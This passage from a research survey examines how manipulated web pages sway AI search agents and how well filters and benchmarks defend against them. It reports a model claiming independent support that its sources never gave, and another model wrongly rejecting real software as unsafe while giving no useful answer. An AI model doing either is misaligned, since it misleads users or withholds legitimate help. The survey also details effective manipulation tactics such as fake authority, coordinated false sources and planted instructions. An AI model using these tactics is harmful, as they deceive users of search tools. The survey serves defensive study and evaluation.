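Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, measured how much traditional spam gets through. They searched Google for 11,800 keywords, a mix of terms for illegal goods and trending searches. They took 1,000 spam pages from the top 50 results, which used five old tricks, including keyword stuffing and link farms. They then gave the same keywords to nine AI search tools, three times each.

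| Stage | Share of arriving spam stopped |
|---|---|
| Interpreting the query | 15.7% |
| Retrieval | 98.2% |
| Writing the answer | 85.2% |

The share that survived all three stages was 0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148, or about 0.22%, so the tools stopped 99.78%.

Much of this protection may have little to do with spotting spam. ChatGPT ran no search for 75.8% of the queries, and in more than two thirds of those cases this was because it mistook a bare keyword for a statement. Someone who asked a full question would not be protected in this way.

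The retrieval figure has a similar problem. The researchers picked each page because it ranked on Google for one exact keyword, but AI tools rewrite queries and often use a different index. Many honest pages would also be missing from the results under those conditions, but the test set contained none for comparison. When the researchers sent the rewritten queries back to Google, 98.16% of them did not return the original spam page, so the change of wording could account for most of the blocking.

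The study's second and better-known finding comes from 450 test websites that Chen, Hong and colleagues built in nine groups of 50. One group was plain, one used an old spam trick, and seven used techniques designed for AI search. An equal split would have given each group 11% of the retrieved pages. The spam group got between 0% and 3.5%, depending on the tool, while the group with pages broken into short passages got the largest share on five of the seven working tools. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding as evidence that text aimed at the model succeeds where old spam fails.

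However, to avoid polluting real searches, the researchers told the tools to search only the researchers' own domain, so the test pages competed only with one another. ChatGPT and Gemini would not open them. The experiment shows which style these tools favor, but not that any page would have ranked in an ordinary search. Liu and colleagues' articles about invented products and concepts are stronger evidence that manipulated text gets past search engines and filters, because they reached live answers without such a restriction.

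### Guards built for other dangers

Companies already sell programs that check text entering or leaving a model. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) tested three of them against fabricated evidence. For each of 247 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote two new versions of one of five source pages. One improved the presentation but kept the facts, and the other added a false claim backed by invented authorities. Comparing the two separates the effect of the falsehood from that of good presentation.

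With no guard, the attack success rate averaged 55.7% across three open-weight models, with an answer that hedged the false claim counted as half a success. IBM's Granite Guardian lowered the rate by 1.7 percentage points, which could be chance, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 lowered it by 3.2. Both guards look for harmful content, which a calm, well-organized page with a wrong fact does not contain.

Nvidia's NeMo Self-Check prompts the answering model to check whether the retrieved pages support its draft. This helps little when one of those pages is false, because the false page supports the false answer. With Llama 4 Scout, NeMo appeared to cut the success rate to 0.4%, but it also refused 98.4% of answers in the clean condition.

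Zheng and colleagues also report that Granite Guardian made 74 of Llama 4 Scout's answers worse and 57 better. They suggest the filter sometimes removed honest passages that contradicted the false claim. But it removed only about 17 of roughly 2,780 passages, too few to have changed 131 answers, so most of the changes probably came from random variation between runs.

A small filter that the researchers trained for this purpose did much better, cutting the success rate from 55.7% to 29.2% while removing 2.3% of ordinary passages and 2.2% of honestly optimized ones. But it was trained on false pages that followed the same template as the test pages. When GPT-5.5 wrote the false pages from an independent template, the filter cut the rate only from 50.6% to 34.4%. None of the false pages in these tests were designed to evade the filter.

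### Detectable but hard to filter

A filter can catch every manipulated page by flagging everything, so detection rates mean little without the false-positive rate, the share of honest texts that the filter flags. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares filters at a fixed false-positive rate. It is unrelated to the 2023 GEO-bench, a set of questions that Aggarwal and colleagues released for measuring visibility in AI answers. Zheng and colleagues built Counter-GEO-Bench from the 2023 set.

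In the 2026 benchmark, a language model ranks up to ten items, mostly products, by their descriptions. The researchers change one description at a time, and the score is the number of places the item rises divided by the largest rise possible in that list. Moving from fifth to third in a list of ten scores 2/9, or 0.22. The researchers tested 15 ways of editing the text on 729 items.

They then tried two filters for removing the edits. The first, a list of promotional words and phrases, flagged 6% of the original descriptions, so they set the second, a language model acting as a judge, to flag 6% as well. Wherever a filter caught an edit, they restored the original text and measured how much of the average gain was left.

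| Type of edit | Gain | Judge flags | Gain left after judge | Gain left after word list | Gain left after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error against the ranker, Llama as writer | 0.179 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Trial and error against the ranker, Qwen as writer | 0.177 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| Several style changes combined | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
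| Added statistics | 0.090 | 74% | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Optimized strings of odd text (StealthRank) | 0.031 | 100% | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |

Nimase and colleagues call effective manipulation "detectable but hard to filter". With the combined style changes, the judge scored a random edited description as more suspicious than a random original 91% of the time. But some honest descriptions also read like sales copy, and a threshold high enough to spare 94% of honest descriptions let most edits through. Flagging the other 31% of edits removed only 14% of the gain, because most of those edits hadn't worked.

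The judge and the word list catch different edits, so using both catches more, but together they flag 10% of honest descriptions. Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. One set to flag 5% of originals in four datasets flagged 43% in the fifth.

A third filter measured how predictable the words were to detect unnatural text. It could detect the odd strings, but these barely changed the rankings. The trial-and-error edits and the main style rewrites passed because they were more predictable than the originals.

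The size of the gains depends heavily on the test. The same StealthRank texts scored 0.25 under their developers' own evaluation script and 0.05 under the shared one. The main ranker was a small, old model, Llama 3.1 8B. None of the methods was designed to fool the judge.

It is also unclear what a filter should remove, because several of the edits in the table are ordinary GEO advice that a seller could follow honestly. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, had already pointed out that matching a page to likely searches is good practice in traditional SEO but can also lead a model to recommend a poor product. The right decision would sometimes depend on whether the claims were true, which a filter can't determine from the text alone.

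### Looking for persuasion

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looks for persuasive language meant to influence the ranker, without judging whether the text is true. A language model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and stories that lead the reader to a conclusion. Two simpler checks look for unnatural strings and inflated relevance. The system moves a flagged item to the bottom of the list and records the reason, so a seller could appeal.

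The score is mostly decided by the strongest device. If that device scores *m*, and *m* is at least 0.65, the total is at least

0.5 + 0.6 × (*m* − 0.65)

The judge scores in steps of 0.1, and the system flags any total of 0.55 or more. A single device scored 0.8 is enough to be flagged, with a total of 0.59, but one scored 0.7 totals only 0.53. In practice, this means a text is flagged if it uses one device forcefully, as 92.9% of the attacks and 0.89% of the honest texts did.

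The main test used 1,152 attacks that a program had repeatedly rewritten to reach first place. SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of those written as reasoning and 96.2% of those written as reviews, with a false-positive rate of 1.2%. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed an item into the top three.

In a smaller test, SCI-Defense also pushed fewer honest items out of the top three than blunter methods did: 0.6%, compared with 4.0% for paraphrasing every candidate and 4.5% for cutting every description to 500 characters.

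Even so, a 1.2% false-positive rate is high when manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 pages are manipulated and the filter catches 93 of them. It will also flag about 1,200 of the 99,900 honest pages, so only 7% of the flagged pages will be manipulated. That share would be much higher in a shop where many sellers cheat.

SCI-Defense caught 98% and 100% of the two kinds of attack on Amazon products, but only 50% and 77% on web passages, where arguments sound less like a sales pitch. It also missed most of the attacks that succeed without making an argument. With the same settings, it flagged about 70% of product descriptions with invented expert quotes, but only 2.7% of those with added statistics and 2.1% of those rewritten in a confident tone.

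The main attacks were unusually easy to spot because they were long, with a median of 4,444 characters compared with 1,240 for honest texts. A rule that flagged anything over 3,437 characters caught 87% of the reasoning attacks and 80% of the reviews. Shortening the attacks to a normal length made this rule useless, and the strict setting of SCI-Defense barely reduced their success. But the shortened attacks reached the top three only 17.5% to 19% of the time, down from 51%. A filter that people can evade may still be worth having if evading it forces them to write weaker text.

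GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the items and judged the texts, which may have helped it recognize its own work. GPT-4o gave similar results when used as the judge, but it comes from the same model family. One listed affiliation is TopCited.ai, a company that already runs SCI-Defense in production. All the published results come from offline tests.

### Demoting pages because they are optimized

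Li and colleagues go further by defining an attack as any malicious use of GEO, even when the page remains accurate, and they try to cancel the advantage that the rewriting gives. Each test question came with ten pages, one of them rewritten by a GEO method. A ranker passed five of the pages to the model, and an attack succeeded if the answer used the rewritten page as a source.

Their system, GEO Defender, has two parts. The first adjusts an existing ranker. In training, it learns to place the original page above its rewritten version, and another relevant page above that version too. To limit side effects, the training tracks how far each page moves from its old position:

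*r* = log(new ranking probability ÷ old ranking probability)

*r* is positive when a page is promoted and negative when it is demoted. The training penalizes the squared difference between the *r* values of the two honest pages to discourage favoring one over the other. The second part is a set of written notes about which sources to trust and when to leave an honest source alone. Another model compiles these notes by comparing successful and failed defenses, and the answering model receives them with each question.

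Across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, GEO Defender cut the average success rate of GEO methods from 50.32% to 6.20%. It was trained on only 36 examples from three of these methods, but it also worked against four others. A filter for unnatural text left the rate at 50.03%, and a fixed cautionary prompt left it at 46.98%.

To measure the cost, the researchers compared how much the answers used the nine unaltered pages with how much honest evidence they used in the clean condition. The average was 94.12%, higher than the 87.80% with no defense. It varied by model, from 86.68% for GPT-5.5 to 105.25% for Claude Opus 4.8, which used more honest evidence than in the clean condition. On GPT-5.5, the two parts had quite different costs:

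| Defense | Attack success | Use of honest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.45% | 89.66% |
| Adjusted ranker | 10.06% | 98.79% |
| Written notes | 10.39% | 77.99% |
| Both | 5.03% | 86.68% |

The adjusted ranker alone provides most of the benefit and loses almost no honest evidence. Adding the notes halves the remaining attacks but makes GPT-5.5 less likely to use honest pages.

These figures leave out honest pages whose publishers used GEO themselves. The rewritten pages kept their facts, so a publisher who ran an accurate article through the same tool would produce the kind of page GEO Defender learns to demote. Some of those articles would have earned a citation before the rewrite, and the defense may rank them lower than they deserve. Counter-GEO-Bench includes honest rewrites for this reason. Its success rates are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who count citations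 rather than false answers.

### Announced filters

Search companies make broader promises than these experiments support. On October 17, 2026, DeepSeek opened its search engine to outside developers. Liu Xiaojie (2026) reports in *DeepSeek更新模型了，还对外开放了搜索引擎* that the company promised to strictly detect SEO cheating, GEO manipulation and low-quality AI text. The engine also supports DeepSeek's own chatbot and handles hundreds of millions of searches a day. The announcement gave no detection rate or false-positive rate. The commentator Xunkong (2026) points out in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* that announcing a filter doesn't mean it can recognize all manipulation.

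DeepSeek's search API gives each result an authority rating. Southern (2026), in *DeepSeek Opens Its In-House Search Engine To Developers*, describes it as a rating of the page, but in Mohanadasan's (2026) test, *I tested DeepSeek's new search API*, it seemed to rate the whole site. Every page from his own site got the lowest rating he saw, and app stores and software registries usually outranked his tools on searches the tools were built for. Mohanadasan sells SEO advice, and his test used only eight cents' worth of queries. If he is right, the rating would keep out many throwaway sites, along with small honest ones, and a false page on a trusted site would benefit from the site's reputation.

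Filtering search results may also miss pages that an agent reaches another way. DeepSeek's *Search & Fetch* guide describes a separate service that retrieves a single page and returns its text. An agent that already has a page's address can fetch it without searching, so protection would also depend on checking fetched pages.

In China, pressure for such filters grew after the 315 Gala exposed the GEO trade in March. According to CGTN (2026), one seller in the program claimed that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could place a product in the top three on almost any AI platform. Some sellers also offered to smear competitors. The China Advertising Association and platforms including Xiaohongshu responded with work on standards and enforcement, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown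 in China* (2026). An industry standard can set limits for sellers, but platforms would still have to act on it to remove content from search results.

Google's spam policy also forbids mass-producing pages to influence its AI answers, but the ban doesn't show how much of this content still gets through. Chen, Hong and colleagues found 1,602 cases of old-style spam in Google's top 50 results for their keywords, despite Google's long-standing rules against it. Their choice of keywords favored spam, so the count doesn't show how common spam is in ordinary searches.

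DeepSeek cited none of Liu and colleagues' articles about invented topics. Someone would have to post accurate articles from the same kind of account to learn whether DeepSeek had detected the false claims or rejected the accounts.

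## Tests that put manipulated pages into search results

To test how a model responds to a manipulated page that gets past filters, researchers let it search as usual but choose the results it receives. They then compare its answers with and without the manipulated page. This method keeps false claims away from real users and holds the other results constant, which live experiments like Liu and colleagues' can't do.

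### Building a test web

A test of this kind needs questions, a false claim for each question, ordinary pages to surround the manipulated page, and a judge (usually another language model) to decide whether the manipulation worked. Four recent tests make these choices differently. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds one unreliable page to real search results. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) generates a small internet and puts a false article at the top of the search results. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) presents FORGE, which replaces real products with invented ones in saved web pages. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents SearchGEO, which compares six kinds of manipulation on the same questions.

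| Test | Ordinary pages | Change | Clean condition | With manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSearch | Five real Google results | One page added at the end | 0.81% unsafe answers on average | 4.6% to 90.5% unsafe answers |
| Synthetic Web | 15,476 generated articles | One false article added at the top | GPT-5 65.1% correct | GPT-5 18.2% correct |
| FORGE | Ten saved pages | Brand replaced in the first three | Invented brand in 0 of 275 answers | Invented brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of answers |
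| SearchGEO | Up to ten saved Google results | First result or first three replaced | 0 of 572 answers endorse the target | 0.0% to 31.4% of answers endorse the target |

The clean condition lets a tester attribute a bad answer to the manipulated page. In SafeSearch, FORGE and SearchGEO, the models almost never made the error in question without that page, so the manipulation caused nearly all the errors in the last column.

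The clean condition also helps to interpret a low attack success rate. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) warns that an agent with a low rate may have resisted the attacks, but it may also have failed at the ordinary task or never retrieved the manipulated text. In Synthetic Web, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 0.3% of questions correctly in the clean condition and 0.0% with the false article. The drop was small only because its accuracy was already near zero.

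### One page at the end of the results

SafeSearch has 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, misinformation and planted instructions. The questions are harmless, such as which antivirus software is best. In each case, GPT-4.1-mini writes an unreliable page, which appears only in the results of the tested model's first search. Dong and colleagues tested 17 models, most in September 2025.

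The attack success rate varied widely with the program that ran the searches. For GPT-4.1-mini, it was 90.5% with the simplest program, which searched once for the user's exact words and gave the model the results. The rate was 77.8% when the model could run up to three searches of its own, and 57.4% in a deep-research setup. For GPT-5, it fell from 18.4% with the simplest program to 5.0% when the model ran its own searches.

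Much of this protection comes from searching more. Models allowed three searches often use fewer. When Dong and colleagues made GPT-4.1-mini use all three, its rate fell from 74.6% to 49.9%, and to 36.7% with nine required searches. But in this test the later searches can only add ordinary pages, which dilute the manipulated one. Pages from a seller who publishes for many related queries would be harder to dilute. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can add a page to the results of every query. It recommends counting manipulated results per search rather than in total.

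The 90.5% figure also depends on how the researchers chose the cases. They kept a case only if the unreliable page fooled Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and that model behaved well without the page. This removes cases that could never work, but every question in the test had therefore already fooled at least one model. The researchers needed 883 candidates to find 60 usable cases of planted instructions and only 192 to find 60 for advertising, so the success rates for the two risks come from very differently selected cases.

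Selecting cases more strictly makes the test harder. Advertising cases that had fooled both Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini on its lowest reasoning setting succeeded against o4-mini 86.4% of the time, compared with 49.7% for cases that had fooled only Qwen3-8B. Dong and colleagues say their rates measure susceptibility in a simulation, not how often assistants fail in the real world.

### A small internet with known facts

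On the real web, a tester rarely knows which pages are accurate, and the answer may already be in the model's training data. Shah and Ozgur avoided both problems by having GPT-5 write four fictional worlds with 77 websites in total. The articles concern invented laws, companies and disputes. Each site has a credibility score that is hidden from the models, and 43% of the sites have low scores. The researchers removed any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

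Each model answered every question ten times in each condition. In the manipulated condition, the top result of the first search was a false article written for that question. The true answer was still available, usually from several independent articles, and the model could search and read up to 100 times.

| Model | Correct, clean condition | Correct, false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
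| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The conflicting evidence didn't make the models investigate further. GPT-5 used its search and reading tools 6.45 times per question without the false article and 6.61 times with it. The model sometimes read several accurate articles and still gave the false answer.

People did far better with the same search tool. On 50 of the questions, they were right 98% of the time in the clean condition and 93% with the false article, so the questions were answerable. The comparison slightly favors people, because each question appeared in both conditions and anyone who saw it twice could have remembered the first attempt.

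The false article had some advantages that a typical false page would lack. It always appeared first and addressed the exact question, while Shah and Ozgur designed the honest articles so that no single one contained the complete answer. They did not test lower positions, and all six models came from OpenAI and are now old. However, *DRNOISE* (2026) reports a similar drop in accuracy, of 66 to 88 percentage points, when a single document directly stated a wrong answer to four models that did well in the clean condition.

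A test set in a fictional world measures how well a model weighs evidence on a subject it knows nothing about. This makes it a good stand-in for events after the model's training, but not for familiar topics, where the model's own knowledge can contradict a false page.

### An invented brand in a real page

FORGE lets models use that knowledge. Luo and Chen saved ten web pages for each of 225 products and services, from phones to restaurants, and asked 12 models for five recommendations. In each of the first three pages, they replaced the most prominent brand with an invented one and changed nothing else. The main test was in Chinese because the 315 Gala's exposé of fake recommendations had prompted the work.

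Gemini 3 Flash recommended the invented brand least often, in 13.3% of its answers, and a small model from Mistral most often, in 73.8%. The average was 42.7%. The rate was highest for restaurants, at 81.7%, and was 22.8% for phones and computers. Without search results, models tend to name the same phone brands but different restaurants. Across the 15 categories, the less these unaided answers agreed, the more often the models recommended the invented brand. This fits the idea that a model's knowledge of a market protects it from manipulated pages.

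The claim in the paper's title holds only for some models, and only when the altered page is the top result. With a single altered page at the top, the rate for six open-weight models ranged from 2% to 27% on digital products. Altering a page in any of the other nine positions usually had little effect, with rates of 1% to 4% across the six models combined. Altering more pages had a much larger effect. One Qwen model's rate rose from 2% with one altered page to 16% with three and 73% with all ten.

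Models that accepted the invented brand often added praise of their own. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that technical communities frequently recommended an invented screen protector, although none of the altered pages said so. A user would reasonably take this to mean that the model had found independent support.

Real sellers can't normally replace a competitor's name in someone else's article, so Luo and Chen tried two other methods on 75 of the products. Adding a promotional paragraph to the first three pages succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 38% for replacing the brand and 78% for replacing the whole text with a synthetic review. The paragraph may have done worst because the real brands were still on the page.

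### Six kinds of manipulation on the same questions

SearchGEO has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each question has a reference answer and a target, usually an invented product or service that the manipulated pages promote. Every model answers each question once in the clean condition and once with each of six manipulations, for 308 cases per model. The success rates cover only the 264 manipulated cases.

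When a model runs its first search, the software returns saved Google results for the main question, with the manipulated pages substituted in. Later queries that resemble the prepared ones can also return manipulated pages. Unrelated queries go to live Google and return only ordinary results. GPT-5.4-mini then judges whether the final answer endorses the target. A recommendation counts as an endorsement even if it comes with a general caution, such as advice to see a doctor.

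| Manipulation | Results replaced | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 1 | 0.3% |
| Search summary that makes a claim missing from the page | 1 | 1.2% |
| Hidden false claim | 1 | 2.4% |
| False authority | 1 | 14.2% |
| False agreement among sources | 3 | 24.8% |
| False authority backed by citations | 3 | 37.2% |

In false authority, a source looks like an institution or an expert. In false agreement, three sources of different types support the same claim without mentioning one another. In the last type, one source claims authority, a second cites it, and a third cites both.

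The averages conceal large differences among the 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed a target. Seven of the others compare as follows:

| Model | All six types | False authority | False agreement | Authority with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
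| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

The models that did well seem to have used different methods. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged some results as appearing coordinated and based its answer on the rest. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per case, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it relied on knowledge from training. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched 4.9 times per case, more than any other model, but endorsed the target more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4-mini did.

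Yes-or-no scoring misses some influence, so a judge also rated how far each answer had moved from the reference answer toward the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 15.0% of cases where authority with citations did not produce an endorsement, the answer still moved by at least 0.3. For the hidden and summary manipulations, the figure was 2.5% to 2.7%, and some of that is probably ordinary variation between runs.

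### Why several sources work better than one

The two most successful manipulations replaced three results and the others replaced one, so their higher success rates could have come from the number of replaced results alone. Chen and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Flash by varying the number of manipulated results. The success rate of false agreement rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. For false authority, they added identical copies of one source, and the success rate stayed about the same.

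This suggests that Gemini 3 Flash responds to apparently independent support rather than to repetition. The finding comes from 44 questions put to one model, the most vulnerable of the 13, so the exact increase may not apply elsewhere. FORGE's results are consistent with it, since the additional altered pages were separate search results rather than copies of one page. However, Luo and Chen did not test repetition. The finding also matches the "synthetic consensus" that Lian Yunbo described in China's GEO trade.

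The tests had different results on how much position matters. In SearchGEO, moving the three agreeing sources to the middle of the list lowered the rate from 77% to 64%, a difference that could be due to chance, and moving them to the bottom left it at 77%. In SafeSearch, GPT-4.1-mini's rate was 94.6% with the bad page first and 90.5% with it last. But in FORGE, a single altered page had little effect below first place. This may be because a model can fill a shopper's list from the first few of many interchangeable pages, whereas three pages that agree stand out anywhere in the results.

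### Choosing the manipulated content

A test that used only hidden instructions would have found almost no difference among SearchGEO's 13 models. Eleven never followed one, and the other two did so once in 44 cases. When the attack was false authority backed by citations, its success rate ranged from 0% to 75% across the same models. Khodayari and colleagues also found that models rarely followed real hidden instructions. In SafeSearch's deep-research setup, planted instructions again succeeded less often than misinformation, averaging 10.5% of cases compared with 57.1%.

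The content of the inserted text matters more than whether it is hidden. On Gemini 3 Flash, a hidden instruction succeeded 2.3% of the time, while a hidden false claim in the same place succeeded 18.2% of the time. Developers have trained models to distrust commands on web pages, but a claim that looks like evidence contains no command for them to distrust.

A useful test should therefore contain mostly fabricated evidence, with several sources that look independent, and should vary how many of them a search returns. It should also include more than one type of fabricated evidence. Kimi K2.6 almost never accepted false agreement but accepted authority with citations in 29.5% of cases, so a test with only the first type would have rated it nearly as safe as GPT-5.4-mini. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) leaves out instructions and adds only credible-looking false evidence. Tests of agents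 that can spend money or run software should still include instructions, because a single successful attack may cause serious harm.

Some misleading pages contain nothing false. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes tests with accurate pages that resemble the question but don't answer it. A seller could publish a truthful product page that closely matches a shopper's request but fails one essential requirement. A fact-checking filter would pass such a page, and a test that used only false claims would omit it.

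### The same models in a different order

SearchGEO and FORGE tested four of the same models but ranked them very differently. The FORGE columns below cover the 75 products on which Luo and Chen tried both methods.

| Model | SearchGEO | FORGE, brand replaced | FORGE, whole text synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 47% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 49% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 35% | 99% |
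| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 19% | 56% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the most vulnerable model in SearchGEO and the least vulnerable in FORGE's main test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed a target in SearchGEO, but it recommended the invented brand in about half of its FORGE answers.

The form of the manipulation explains part of this. GPT-5.4-mini wrote all of SearchGEO's manipulated pages from scratch, so they resemble FORGE's fully synthetic reviews more than its altered pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of all 12 FORGE models on synthetic reviews. It may be good at detecting artificial pages but have little to detect when one name changes in a genuine article.

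Language also affects the results. When Luo and Chen repeated the brand replacement in English on 30 products, Gemini 3 Flash's rate was 38 percentage points higher than in similar Chinese categories, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 20 points lower. That puts Gemini at about 60% and Claude at about 47%. Gemini's rate was also higher than Claude's in SearchGEO, but with so few products, the difference here could be chance.

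Neither explanation accounts for the gap between 47% and zero. The models in FORGE received a fixed set of pages and had to name five products, so accepting an invented one was easy and seemed harmless. The models in SearchGEO could search again, and many of their questions concerned health, money or legal trouble. A vulnerability rate describes a model on a particular task, so testers who want to predict how a model will behave on a future web need tasks like those its users will give it.

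### When a model rejects the real thing

A model can get a perfect score in these tests by refusing to recommend anything unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues found signs of this in a smaller experiment about OpenClaw, a real open-source AI assistant with add-ons called skills. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend skills for ten sensitive jobs, first with ordinary search results and then with three false sources promoting an invented skill.

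| Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Clean: gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Manipulated: recommended the invented skill | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

GPT-5.4-mini had endorsed only two of the 264 targets in the main test, but here it accepted every invented skill and supplied the command to install it. On a matched set of 18 cases across OpenClaw and two other systems with skills, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17, the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude accepted none. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude had looked almost equally safe in the main test, but they failed in opposite directions when the subject changed.

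Claude's false rejections were fairly specific. It made none in three clean cases about another AI assistant or in eight about ordinary developer tools. When the researchers changed four of the OpenClaw jobs so that the skill would only read information, Claude stopped calling the software illegitimate, although it still gave no useful answer in three of the four. The experiment shows that over-rejection happens, but it has too few cases to show how common it is.

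Some defenses against manipulated pages also remove legitimate recommendations. Luo and Chen tested a filter that allows a brand only if the model could have named it without searching. It removed the invented brand in 95% of cases, but also removed 62% to 79% of the legitimate recommendations. A second filter, which required a brand to appear in at least four of the ten pages, removed the invented brand in 90% of cases and 52% to 73% of the legitimate recommendations.

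Telling the models to be skeptical had less predictable effects. In FORGE, a warning about unfamiliar brands raised the manipulation's average success rate by 10.5 percentage points, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luo and Chen suspect that the warning draws the model's attention to a name it would otherwise have ignored. In SearchGEO, a more detailed prompt about checking sources lowered the rate for all three models tested, for example from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7.

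Over-rejection matters especially in a projected search environment because much of the future web will concern real products, laws and events that are newer than the model. A filter based on what the model already knows would reject all of these. The clean condition should therefore include real but unfamiliar things that the model ought to recommend, and testers should report both the attack success rate and how often the model wrongly rejects these things.

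### What the tests take for granted

All four tests assume that manipulated pages appear in the search results. SearchGEO guarantees that the model's first search returns one. On the live web, a model's first search would not return most manipulated pages, so the success rate across all questions would be much lower.

This assumption can also change which manipulation looks most dangerous. Suppose a seller can get one page into the results 10% of the time, but three supporting pages only 2% of the time. False authority would then succeed in 10% × 14.2% = 1.4% of attempts, and authority with citations in 2% × 37.2% = 0.7%. These placement rates are invented, but three pages are harder to place than one, and SearchGEO doesn't measure how much harder.

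Luo and Chen offer some evidence that getting a manipulated page into search results is feasible. In 52.4% of their searches, the first result came from a site where anyone can post. Someone could reach those readers without getting a new website to rank, though their post would still have to become as prominent as the one already there. *Lazy Grounding* makes added pages compete with Google's results. Its software combines the two, ranks all the pages by similarity to the query and returns the usual number. An added page can therefore be left out, but the test uses the researchers' ranker rather than a commercial one.

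About 30% of the ordinary results saved for SearchGEO contain only the search engine's short summary, because paywalls and blocks on automated visitors kept the software from fetching the page. A model comparing a full false article with a two-line summary of an accurate one has less reason to prefer the accurate one. This probably raises the success rates somewhat, but Chen and colleagues did not rerun the test with complete pages.

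The manipulated pages also come from the testers rather than from people who make money this way. GPT-5.4-mini wrote SearchGEO's pages, judged the answers and was one of the models tested. As a check on the choice of writer, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample of the pages and tested GPT-5.4-mini on them, and at most one of the 308 outcomes changed. But GPT-5.4-mini resisted nearly all the pages in either version, so the choice of writer could still matter for models that are easier to fool.

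Neither SafeSearch nor Luo and Chen looked for the most effective wording. In SafeSearch, asking for a more persuasive page was enough to raise the success rate, and Luo and Chen describe their results as a lower bound on what a determined seller could achieve. None of the four tests lets a page's writer see the model's answer and try again.

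## Whether search agents recover after reading a false claim

A search agent can accept a false claim early in its research and drop it later. Scoring only the final answer doesn't distinguish this agent from one that rejected the claim at once, so it doesn't show whether further searching helps agents correct themselves. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the intermediate steps. Their test, HAE-GEO, promotes invented brands, much as the Apollo-9 broadcast did.

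### From seeing a claim to recommending it

HAE-GEO runs on a closed collection of 72,039 real web pages. The questions cover eight kinds of products and services, including sunscreen, power banks, baby food and travel agencies. Bi and colleagues invented 154 brands and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce 770 false pages, five per brand. They made three versions of this set, with the same brands and the same underlying claims but a different presentation:

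1. A bare assertion, typically in a personal or community post, with little to support it.
2. The same claim in a plausible context, such as a buying guide or ranking that also contains true information.
3. The same claim with apparent corroboration, such as ratings, certifications and customer feedback on several pages.

Ten models answered the same 120 questions in Chinese with each version mixed into the real pages, and again in the clean condition. A search returned only titles, addresses and dates, so an agent had to open a page to read it. After ten rounds, the agent had to answer.

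Bi and colleagues then looked for five events in the record of each run:

- Exposure: a search result or opened page from the false set shows the agent the invented brand.
- Adoption: before its final answer, the agent writes something that treats the brand as a candidate or accepts a claim in its favor.
- Verification: the agent searches for independent information about the brand, then opens a page from outside the false set that contains something new.
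- Recovery: the agent adopts the brand, later verifies it, and does not endorse it in the end.
- Endorsement: the final answer presents the brand positively, even if only as "worth considering".

A run can skip any of these. The main score is

fooled rate = exposed runs that end in endorsement ÷ all exposed runs

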